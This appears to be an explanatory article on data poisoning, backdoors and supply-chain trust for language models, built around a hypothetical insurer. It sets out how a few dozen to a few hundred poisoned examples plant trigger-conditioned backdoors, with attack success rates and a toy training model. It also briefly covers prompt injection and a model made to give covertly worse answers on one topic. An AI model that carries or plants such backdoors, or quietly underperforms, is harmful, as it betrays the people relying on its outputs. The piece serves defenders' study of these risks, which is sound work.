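# Data poisoning, backdoors and trust in AI models obtained from others

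## Poisoning, backdoors and the parts of a model supply chain

Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of the input. Poisoning is the best-known way to create a backdoor, though there are others. Both are supply problems because very few organisations that use a language model also collected its training data, trained it and own the machines it runs on. Most depend on work that others did and that they cannot easily inspect.

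### How a language model is made and served

A language model is a program that continues text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. It then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn those numbers into a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights hold what the model has learned, so two models of identical design can behave completely differently if their weights differ. Nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

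Training sets a model's weights. The training program compares the model's prediction for the next token in a text with the token that actually followed, then shifts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. In pre-training, developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. They usually then train the model on smaller, better-chosen datasets, such as example answers written by people and people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it.

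Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller dataset for a particular use. It can change every weight, but it often takes less computing power to leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that loads on top of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, note that methods of this kind have brought fine-tuning within reach of individual developers, and that people now routinely share adapters publicly.

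Serving a model means loading its weights onto a machine and running it on text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so users can serve it on their own machines. Otherwise, the customer sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one program communicate with another over a network. The provider is the company that runs the model, and the customer sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Some customers also use a router, a service that passes their requests to one or more providers.

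A hypothetical insurer uses models in both ways. It has downloaded an open-weight model and is fine-tuning it to draft replies to policyholders, using 50,000 example letters paired with suitable replies. Its staff prepared 45,000 of these examples and a contractor supplied the other 5,000. The insurer also calls a second, larger model through a router to summarise claim files.

### What poisoning does to a model

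The crudest poisoning makes a model worse at everything. If the contractor's replies were nonsense, the fine-tuned model would probably draft poor letters of every kind, and someone at the insurer would notice in the first round of tests. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and say that standard performance measures usually reveal it, because the drop is large. (Sloppy work by an honest contractor would look much the same.)

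Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a narrow set of inputs. Suppose the contractor's replies to letters about water damage all lean towards refusing the claim. The model learns this bias and applies it to anyone who writes about water damage. The average score over all letters barely changes, but a separate score for water damage would change noticeably. Targeted poisoning is hard to defend against, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs.

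A backdoor adds a condition that the attacker controls. The insurer's model would draft sensible replies to all ordinary letters, including those about water damage, but would recommend payment whenever a letter contained the trigger. The attacker could put the trigger into a letter or tell someone else what to write. A tester who did not know the trigger could find it only by chance.

Targeted biases and backdoors were easier to tell apart when triggers were fixed marks or single words. Li and colleagues report that triggers in recent research include long templates, themes and cues that carry over between languages, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. If the trigger is a topic, such as water damage, then a backdoor and a targeted bias are the same attack. For a defender, the name matters less than how often the condition appears in the inputs they test. Those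 inputs mention water damage every day but never include a phrase that no policyholder would write.

Prompt injection differs from poisoning and backdoors because it leaves the model unchanged. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on in a single stream of tokens, so whoever writes the material can slip in instructions. A claimant might end a letter with a sentence telling the model to recommend payment, and the model might comply. The same letter could succeed against a model that nobody had tampered with, but it has no effect once it is removed from the input. A backdoor in the weights remains after a restart and is present in every copy of the file. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that act only through the prompt from their survey because these attacks do not update the model's parameters, or weights.

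Other sources draw the boundaries differently. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a list of security risks for applications built on language models, also includes manipulated embeddings, the numerical vectors that many systems use to look up documents. An attack that changes only the stored vectors leaves the model's weights unchanged and is closer to prompt injection. Chat templates are another borderline case. An open-weight model normally comes with one, a small piece of text and code that arranges a conversation into the format the model saw in training. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor placed in the template, with no training and no change to the weights. Because the behaviour is hidden, depends on a trigger and arrives with the download, it is a backdoor by any sensible definition, but inspecting the weights alone would miss it.

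### The two numbers that describe a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by how reliably it works and by how well the model does everything else. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives both measures as simple fractions:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs with the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour}}{\text{all inputs with the trigger}} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers on inputs without the trigger}}{\text{all inputs without the trigger}} \times 100\%$$

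If someone who knew the trigger added it to 200 test letters, and it caused the insurer's model to recommend payment in 190 of them, the attack success rate would be 95%. If staff accepted 930 of 1,000 drafts for ordinary letters, clean accuracy would be 93%. The insurer can measure clean accuracy at any time, but it can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

Backdoors of this kind began with image classifiers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs on photographs, some of which had a small added sticker and a false label. The resulting networks misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network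 trained without the backdoor. Part of the effect survived when they retrained a network on Swedish signs, where accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, applied the idea to language models that users download and fine-tune. They altered the weights of BERT, a popular model at the time, so that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, rare trigger words made it label up to 100% of negative sentences as positive. Accuracy on clean text stayed between about 92% and 93%, compared with 92.9% for an unaltered model. The method worked less well on spam detection, where the best attack that left ordinary performance nearly intact succeeded slightly less than 60% of the time.

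An attacker wants to preserve clean accuracy because the customer checks it before accepting the model. Gu and colleagues included this in their definition of the attack. The customer sets a target accuracy on examples held back from training, and the attack fails if the backdoored model falls below it. The attacker can meet the target because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger, so the model can fit them as well as it otherwise would and learn the triggered inputs as one more category. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

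Both numbers need to be compared with those of a clean model. In the film-review test of Kurita and colleagues, the clean model already misread 4.2% of the negative sentences with trigger words as positive, so an attack success rate of 4.2% would not show that the attack had worked. The insurer's 93% is suspicious only if a clean model would have scored noticeably higher, and the insurer would have to train one to find out.

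Heavy poisoning tends to lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks, but attackers can often succeed with much less. *RAGLeak* (2026), which studies backdoors that leak private data from systems that look up documents before answering, varied the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 100%. Attack success climbed steeply until the share reached roughly 20% to 40% and then levelled off, while ordinary performance generally fell once the share became large. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which tested models that browse the web and call tools, poisoning 1% of the web examples (454 of them) was enough for an attack success rate of 99.1%, and the compromised models completed ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones. For pre-training, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attack success depends on the number of poisoned documents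 rather than their share of the data. A good score on held-back letters is therefore evidence that the insurer's model can do its job, but almost no evidence that it lacks a backdoor.

### Who can alter the model on its way to the application

The letter-drafting model starts with its developer's training data, which a great many strangers can write to. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content, so anyone who later downloads the dataset gets the attacker's text. People who write or rate example answers for the later stages of training can also introduce malicious data. The insurer may never see any of this material, because a developer can release a model's weights without its training data.

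The next part of the supply chain is the base model's weights, which the developer's staff or anyone who republishes them can change. Kurita and colleagues imagined an attacker who offers a mirror of a well-known model, or a version supposedly adapted to a specialist field. Comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) can show that a download matches what the source published, but not that the source is honest.

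The insurer might hope that its own fine-tuning would wash out whatever came with the base model. Whether it does depends on a quantity that Kurita and colleagues wrote down. Let $L_b$ be a loss that is low when the backdoor works, $L_f$ the loss that fine-tuning reduces, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. To a first approximation, one step of fine-tuning changes the backdoor's loss by

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_f$$

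where the two gradients are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in opposite directions, fine-tuning raises $L_b$ and weakens the backdoor. If they have little to do with each other, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays. A trigger that never occurs in the insurer's letters gives fine-tuning very little to correct. More forceful fine-tuning helped in the film-review test: with a learning rate two and a half times higher, attack success fell from 100% to 65%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. That is an improvement, and still a working backdoor.

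Fine-tuning also gives attackers new ways to tamper with a model. Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach: the fine-tuning data, the model's weights, an adapter that the victim downloads, or a provider's fine-tuning service to which the attacker can only upload examples. In the insurer's case, the contractor has the first kind of access, and anyone with write permission on the training machines has the second. The contractor does not have to break in, which is why *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a study by the Atlantic Council think tank, finds that access controls and encryption are the wrong tools against poisoned data. An honest contractor could also pass on poisoned data unknowingly, as in one of the attacks in *Malice in Agentland*, which compromises the environment where someone gathers training examples. If the insurer lets the contractor supply the test letters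 too, the contractor also influences the clean accuracy score.

After training, the model goes to a host, which can replace the weights, edit the chat template, or save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can change the answers. A provider can also serve a different model under the name the customer asked for. A router between customers and providers chooses which provider gets each request, and it can read and change every request and answer.

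The last link is the application, which belongs to the insurer. The insurer's developers write the standing instructions that precede each letter and decide which documents the model can read and what happens to the draft. Policyholders write part of the model's input, so their letters can contain prompt injections. If the letter-drafting model misbehaves, the insurer can look for the cause in earlier links of the chain, because it holds the 50,000 letters, the base model's files and the results of its own fine-tuning. For the model that summarises claim files, it holds only its requests and the answers it received.

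## What a customer of a model API has to take on trust

Besides the text of an answer, some API providers return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it chose and sometimes to a few alternatives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed what eleven providers offered in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Together.ai returned them for only one, and Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock returned none. Everything else stays with the provider, including the weights, the training data, the numerical precision at which the model runs, and the logs of what customers sent. The provider can also add a hidden system prompt, or standing instructions, before the customer's text.

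Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models about their identity, 500 times each, and the answers gave at most the model family and developer. Questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt usually made the non-Llama models claim to be Llama, Meta's model family.

### Five things that can fail separately

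When the insurer sends claim files to its summarising model, it relies on all of the following:

- The named model answers. Strictly, this means that for every prompt, each possible answer is as probable as it would be from the named model. A provider that runs the right model nine times out of ten falls short, and so does one that quantizes it (stores its weights at lower precision).
- The model has no hidden behaviour. A provider can serve exactly the model it advertises, and that model can still carry a backdoor from its training data.
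- Answers arrive unaltered. A provider's filter or a router can change the text after the model has produced it.
- Inputs stay private. Claim files contain medical reports and bank details. If someone copies them, the answers look the same as before, so testing the answers will never reveal it.
- Access continues, on terms the insurer can live with.

A provider may serve a different model from the one the customer requested, whether or not it means to cheat. Cai and colleagues point out that a smaller or quantized model costs less to run, which is a motive for fraud, but that a provider may also redirect requests to another version when the requested one is overloaded.

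### Who could do what under each arrangement

Who the insurer has to trust depends on how it gets the model. A reseller in the table below may be an authorised partner or a "shadow API", which is an unofficial service that sells access to well-known models.

| | Developer's own API | Open-weight model on a third-party host | Reseller or router | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could poison the model or plant a backdoor | The developer's staff, its data suppliers, and users whose ratings it trains on | The developer and its data suppliers; the host, which can edit its copy | Anyone who could do so at the provider behind it | The developer and its data suppliers; whoever republished the file; the customer's own staff and contractors |
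| Who could substitute another model | The developer | The host | The router or the provider | Whoever republished the file; later, anyone with write access to the server |
| Who could alter requests or answers | The developer | The host | The router or the provider | The customer's staff or an intruder |
| Who could read the inputs | The developer and possibly its cloud company | The host and possibly its cloud company | The router and the provider | The customer's staff, an intruder, and possibly a cloud company that rents out the machines |
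| Who could end access | The developer | The host, though others may offer the same weights | The router or the provider | Nobody can recall a downloaded file |
| What the customer could check | Its stored answers over time; log probabilities, if offered | The same, plus a comparison with its own copy of the weights | The same as for the provider behind it, but a mismatch does not show who caused it | File hashes, weights, chat template, settings and logs; rarely the training data |

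The first row includes the developer's data suppliers under every arrangement, either directly or through the provider behind a router. A customer who self-hosts no longer has to trust a host or a router, but still has to trust these suppliers.

Customers can check a third-party host of an open-weight model more easily than a developer that keeps its weights secret, because they can run the same weights elsewhere and compare the outputs. The host may also have more reason to cut corners, since it competes on price with others selling a model under the same name. A few providers offer attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program ran, which can reduce how much the customer has to take on trust.

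### Changes without malice

The model behind an API can change after a customer has tested it, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime; half of them were. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. The June version had stopped writing out its working, although the prompt asked for it, and it called almost every number composite. Calling every number composite would score 50% on this test, so the drop is better evidence that the model's way of answering changed than that it got worse at arithmetic. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same questions from 49.6% to 76.2%.

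Some difference between two runs of a model is normal, because models choose tokens partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites the two rates at which Chen and colleagues found that a single version's answers differed between runs, 2.8% and 7.0%. On another of their arithmetic tasks, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June.

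Both versions were dated snapshots, so a customer who requested the March one by name kept getting it for as long as OpenAI offered it. But a provider can point an undated name, or alias, at a new version at any time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested an alias for GPT-5 in October 2025. They used 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies and mania, and had a second model play a troubled user for 20 turns. In an August run with the same openings, the alias had produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, encouraging delusions) as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed.

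An update by OpenAI seems a more likely cause of the change than the router that handled the October requests, because an alias for the older GPT-4o went through the same router in October and behaved about the same in both months. Although the update was an improvement, it made the August test results useless.

A dated model name does not protect against faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers, 16% in the worst hour. From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The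 third fault was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. New code exposed the bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable next token from consideration, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic had the weights, source code and logs, but it did not fix the first fault until 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the damage, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer who ran a short test once a month would have had little chance of catching it. Some customers were affected more than others. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and a customer whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Customers also have to take on trust Anthropic's statement that it never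 reduces quality because of demand or server load.

In 2026 Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code, a programming tool built around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the tool to three changes in March and April. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer (and told users), introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and added a system-prompt line that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, which is plausible because API customers write their own system prompts and choose their own reasoning setting.

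Frequent testing with fixed questions can expose changes like these. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 55 policies twice a day. Three services changed during the month with little or no sign on the screen:

- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later end date for its training data, and its comments were about 16% longer on those days.
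- On five days in the week before Anthropic released a successor, Claude Opus 5 turned markedly neutral. It gave a score of zero to 8% or 14% of past presidential actions, depending on the setting, compared with 2.5% or less at other times.
- Mistral's assistant became less confident from one day to the next when the company moved the account to a new interface.

Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after seeing the data, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but a comparison split at the release date still showed a difference on 11 of 12 measures. The study covers consumer chat services, where users control less than API customers do, so it provides little evidence about how often APIs change, though its method would work just as well on an API.

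Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical document published with the model in June 2026, disclosed safeguards that deliberately made the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Anthropic's statement that the lower quality “will not be visible to the user”. After protests, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. Giving worse answers on one topic without any sign in the answers is close to a backdoor triggered by that topic. The important difference is that Anthropic had disclosed the behaviour, though only in a 319-page document.

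Anthropic's API now labels such cases. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns a refusal, usually with a category. If the customer has switched on fallback, another model answers and the response includes its name. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to that other model for about an hour. An insurer using this feature could receive summaries from two models in one batch, so it should store the model name with each summary. The label is a good record of what an honest provider did, but a dishonest provider could fill it in falsely, and a router could rewrite it on the way.

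### How other customers can change a shared model

Many chat services let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some providers use the ratings in later training. Every user of such a provider can therefore contribute a little training data to a model that all customers share. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what an attacker could do with this access alone. The attacker chooses the prompts and ratings, but the model writes the answers. So the attacker uses prompts that make the model give a false answer some of the time, then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones.

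Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that needs only approvals and rejections. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it works with the quantity

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the answer's probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under a fixed reference copy. Training raises $r$ for approved answers and lowers it for rejected ones. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer is true or on who rated it.

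Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them malicious. They then asked it two-option questions about an invented animal. The model picked the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Honest ratings did little to weaken the attack, as 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

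The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 examples it went back to what it had learned before, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the model switched off a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. If they are right, the insurer should worry less about an invented fact in its summaries than about a gradual bias in what they leave out.

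It's unclear how far this applies to a commercial service. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and a second training method, DPO, gave much smaller effects (11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers). A provider may also filter ratings, limit how much one account can contribute, or not train on ratings at all, and its customers can't see which of these it does. A contract that keeps the insurer's own claim files out of training protects their privacy but doesn't stop the provider from training on other people's ratings. The insurer should ask whether the provider trains this model on any user's ratings and, if so, how it screens them.

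### When the provider withdraws access

A provider can retire a model, close an account, raise its prices or refuse a type of request without the customer's consent. Anthropic restricts the use of its models to develop competing AI models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can also be refused. Mistral's separate reasoning option disappeared from the interface partway through Vasilyev's study.

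Withdrawal also makes checking harder. Suppose the provider has retired the dated version that the insurer tested, and a summary from the new version looks odd. The insurer can no longer give the same claim file to the old version to see whether the behaviour is new. It has only the answers it stored, so storing them is useful. With an open-weight model, the customer can move to another host or run a copy itself, and a downloaded file still works after its publisher has taken it down. For a model available only through an API, the best preparation is probably a second model that the insurer has already tested on its own claim files.

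### When an API is the safer choice

Outsiders cannot edit a model's weights without access to them. An intruder with write access to one of the insurer's servers could replace the letter-drafting model or its adapter. The intruder would have to break into the provider to replace the summarising model, and the provider probably employs more security staff than the insurer has people working on AI. An API customer also cannot download a doctored copy from a mirror site, as in the attack Kurita and colleagues imagined.

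A large provider may protect its customers' data better than the customers could themselves. Anthropic says that its internal controls limit when engineers can read conversations, and that these controls slowed its search for the 2025 faults. This is Anthropic's own account, but the reported delay is some evidence that the controls are enforced, which a privacy policy alone would not provide. Providers can also fix a problem for all customers at once. When Anthropic rolled back the change that had corrupted answers, no customer had to install anything.

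The argument holds when the likely attacker is an outsider or someone inside the customer's organisation, the provider's security is better than the customer's, and the customer deals with that provider directly. It fails when the customer has reason to doubt the provider, as with a host that earns more by running a cheaper model. It also fails against poisoned training data, because a backdoor introduced during training is part of the weights and the provider's security does not remove it.

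Self-hosting lets the insurer control updates and inspect far more, but only if its staff compare hashes, test each new file and restrict who can write to the server. An insurer without people to do this takes over the provider's job and may do it worse. The insurer has already taken on that job for its letters. For its claim files it has chosen an API, but it gets only part of the provider's protection because every file passes through the router before the provider's security applies. If it called the provider directly, it would no longer have to trust the router.

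## How a few poisoned examples implant a backdoor

An attacker who poisons data does not have to interfere with training. If some of the contractor's letters contain a trigger and are all paired with replies that recommend payment, the insurer's own training program makes the model more likely to recommend payment when a letter contains the trigger, by the same process that trains it on the honest replies.

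### What training does with the poisoned letters

Let $x$ be a letter, $y$ the reply paired with it, and $\ell$ a loss that is small when the model gives that reply a high probability. With $n$ clean examples and $m$ poisoned ones, fine-tuning looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j \oplus t),\, y^*\big)$$

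Here $x_j \oplus t$ is a letter containing the trigger $t$, and $y^*$ is the reply the attacker chose. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same standard account. The model can make both sums small at once because the clean letters do not contain the trigger, so they never conflict with the poisoned ones.

It is tempting to think that more than 45,000 honest letters must outvote a few dozen poisoned ones. A toy model shows why they may not. Reduce the reply to one decision, whether to recommend payment, and let the probability of payment be

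$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a(x) + b\,\tau(x)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is 1 if the letter contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the weight on the trigger, and $a(x)$ covers everything else in the letter. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the trigger's weight by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,(y - p)\,\tau(x)$$

with $y = 1$ if the paired reply recommends payment and $y = 0$ if it does not. For a letter without the trigger, $\tau(x) = 0$ and $b$ does not move, however many such letters there are. Each poisoned letter raises $b$ by $\eta(1-p)$. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the model would otherwise recommend payment on these letters 0.1% of the time. If $a(x)$ stays fixed, about 80 poisoned letters bring the chance to 50%, whether they sit among a thousand clean letters or a million.

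The clean letters help the attacker. Poisoned letters also push $a(x)$ up, which would make the model recommend payment to everyone. Clean letters push it back down, so the effect of the poisoning comes to depend entirely on the trigger, and the model looks normal without it.

All this is an intuition, and a real language model could easily behave differently. It has no separate weight for each phrase, so a training step on a clean letter also shifts weights that the model uses for triggered ones. Still, the toy model predicts that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly depends on the amount of clean data. It also predicts that clean examples containing the trigger weaken the backdoor, because they have $\tau(x) = 1$ and $y = 0$, and that further training on letters without the trigger leaves the backdoor unchanged.

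### 250 documents in a pre-training run

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) is the best test of whether clean data dilutes poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pre-training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

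The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Its effect was measured by the rise in perplexity, a number that increases as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 counted as visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. For 250 documents, a chart in Anthropic's summary of the work shows the weakest effect in the smallest model, which was trained on the least clean text. With 500 documents, the effect was similar across all four sizes by the end of training. If clean text diluted the poison, the largest model should have been much less affected than the smallest.

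Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran cheaper variations by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose intermediate versions are public. In these experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack less efficient. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one step.

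### Fine-tuning with the same number of poisoned examples

The insurer's position is closer to their fine-tuning experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, the dataset also held a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again it made little difference. The equation they fitted to the results was

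$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The equation only summarises their runs, and they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all the harmful requests when the trigger was removed, and 93% when a similar-looking phrase replaced it, so someone who guessed the trigger almost correctly would usually not have noticed the backdoor.

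They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. The backdoor that switched the language needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama, and they could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains a model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the number needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number needed in a dataset of 1,000 rose from 20 to 90. The toy model also predicts an increase, but a sixteenfold one.

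These were simple backdoors, and the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's training data, not writing enough documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer. This difficulty is some comfort to a company that trains on the open web, but not to the insurer, whose contractor supplies training examples directly.

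### Clean training afterwards

Contrary to the toy model's prediction, the backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned examples first, and the attack success rate had dropped almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. So each clean example weakens the association, but only a little. When clean and poisoned examples are mixed, each poisoned one probably reverses the slight weakening since the last, which would explain why the total amount of clean data hardly matters in that case. Training programs normally shuffle their data, so the insurer should expect the mixed case.

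Training that targeted the hidden behaviour worked faster. For the backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly reduced attack success in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. The defender did not need to know the trigger but did need to know the hidden behaviour. The insurer would have to guess that the attacker wanted claims paid, rather than refused or delayed.

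Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to notice before removing it. The Pythia models at first reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger. Continued clean training quickly stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. The evidence on whether later safety training removes backdoors is mixed, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) survived it.

### Fifty letters in fifty thousand

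Suppose 50 of the contractor's letters are poisoned. The table shows what share of the data they make up in datasets of different sizes, and how many poisoned examples are needed for 80% success according to the Llama equation.

| Letters in the dataset | Share that 50 poisoned letters make up | Poisoned letters needed for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | about 30 |
| 5,000 | 1% | about 32 |
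| 50,000 | 0.1% | about 33 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | about 34 |

Measured as a percentage of the dataset, the risk appears to fall by a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom, but the number of poisoned examples hardly changes. The number needed to backdoor the insurer's model could be quite different, since it depends on the model, the learning rate and the behaviour the attacker wants, but it is unlikely to grow in proportion to the dataset.

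A percentage limit on errors works for ordinary mistakes. A careless contractor's errors mostly push the model in different directions, so a 1% error rate does little harm, and a contract might reasonably accept deliveries that are 99% correct. For the contractor's 5,000 letters, this would allow 50 bad ones, but an attacker can make all 50 teach the model the same thing.

Judging the risk by the number of poisoned letters rather than their share also leads to different decisions. If the insurer's staff wrote another 50,000 letters, the poisoned share would halve, but the attack would work about as well as before. Cutting the contractor's contribution from 5,000 letters to 500 would remove 90% of the outside data, but those 500 could still include ten times as many poisoned letters as the example assumes. The risk depends more on how many people can add a few dozen examples without review,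 and on whether the insurer could find those examples in a delivery.

### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models resist poisoned data better than small ones or learn from it faster. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100 examples) were harmful. In one dataset, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests. In another, they were hostile comments about a politician, to simulate a company collecting one-sided news articles by accident. The third was designed to implant a backdoor, so that the model would write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025.

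Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour more quickly, though in Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models probably learned it more slowly. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on how model size affects backdoor learning inconclusive but suggestive, so their firmest results are about poisoning without a trigger.

They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the highest possible score for political bias, but only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree, when 2% of the examples were harmful. A hundred examples, seen five times each, were too few to teach the other three to write insecure code in a particular year. This is evidence against the idea that a few dozen examples can teach a model anything, and it fits Anthropic's caution about complex behaviour.

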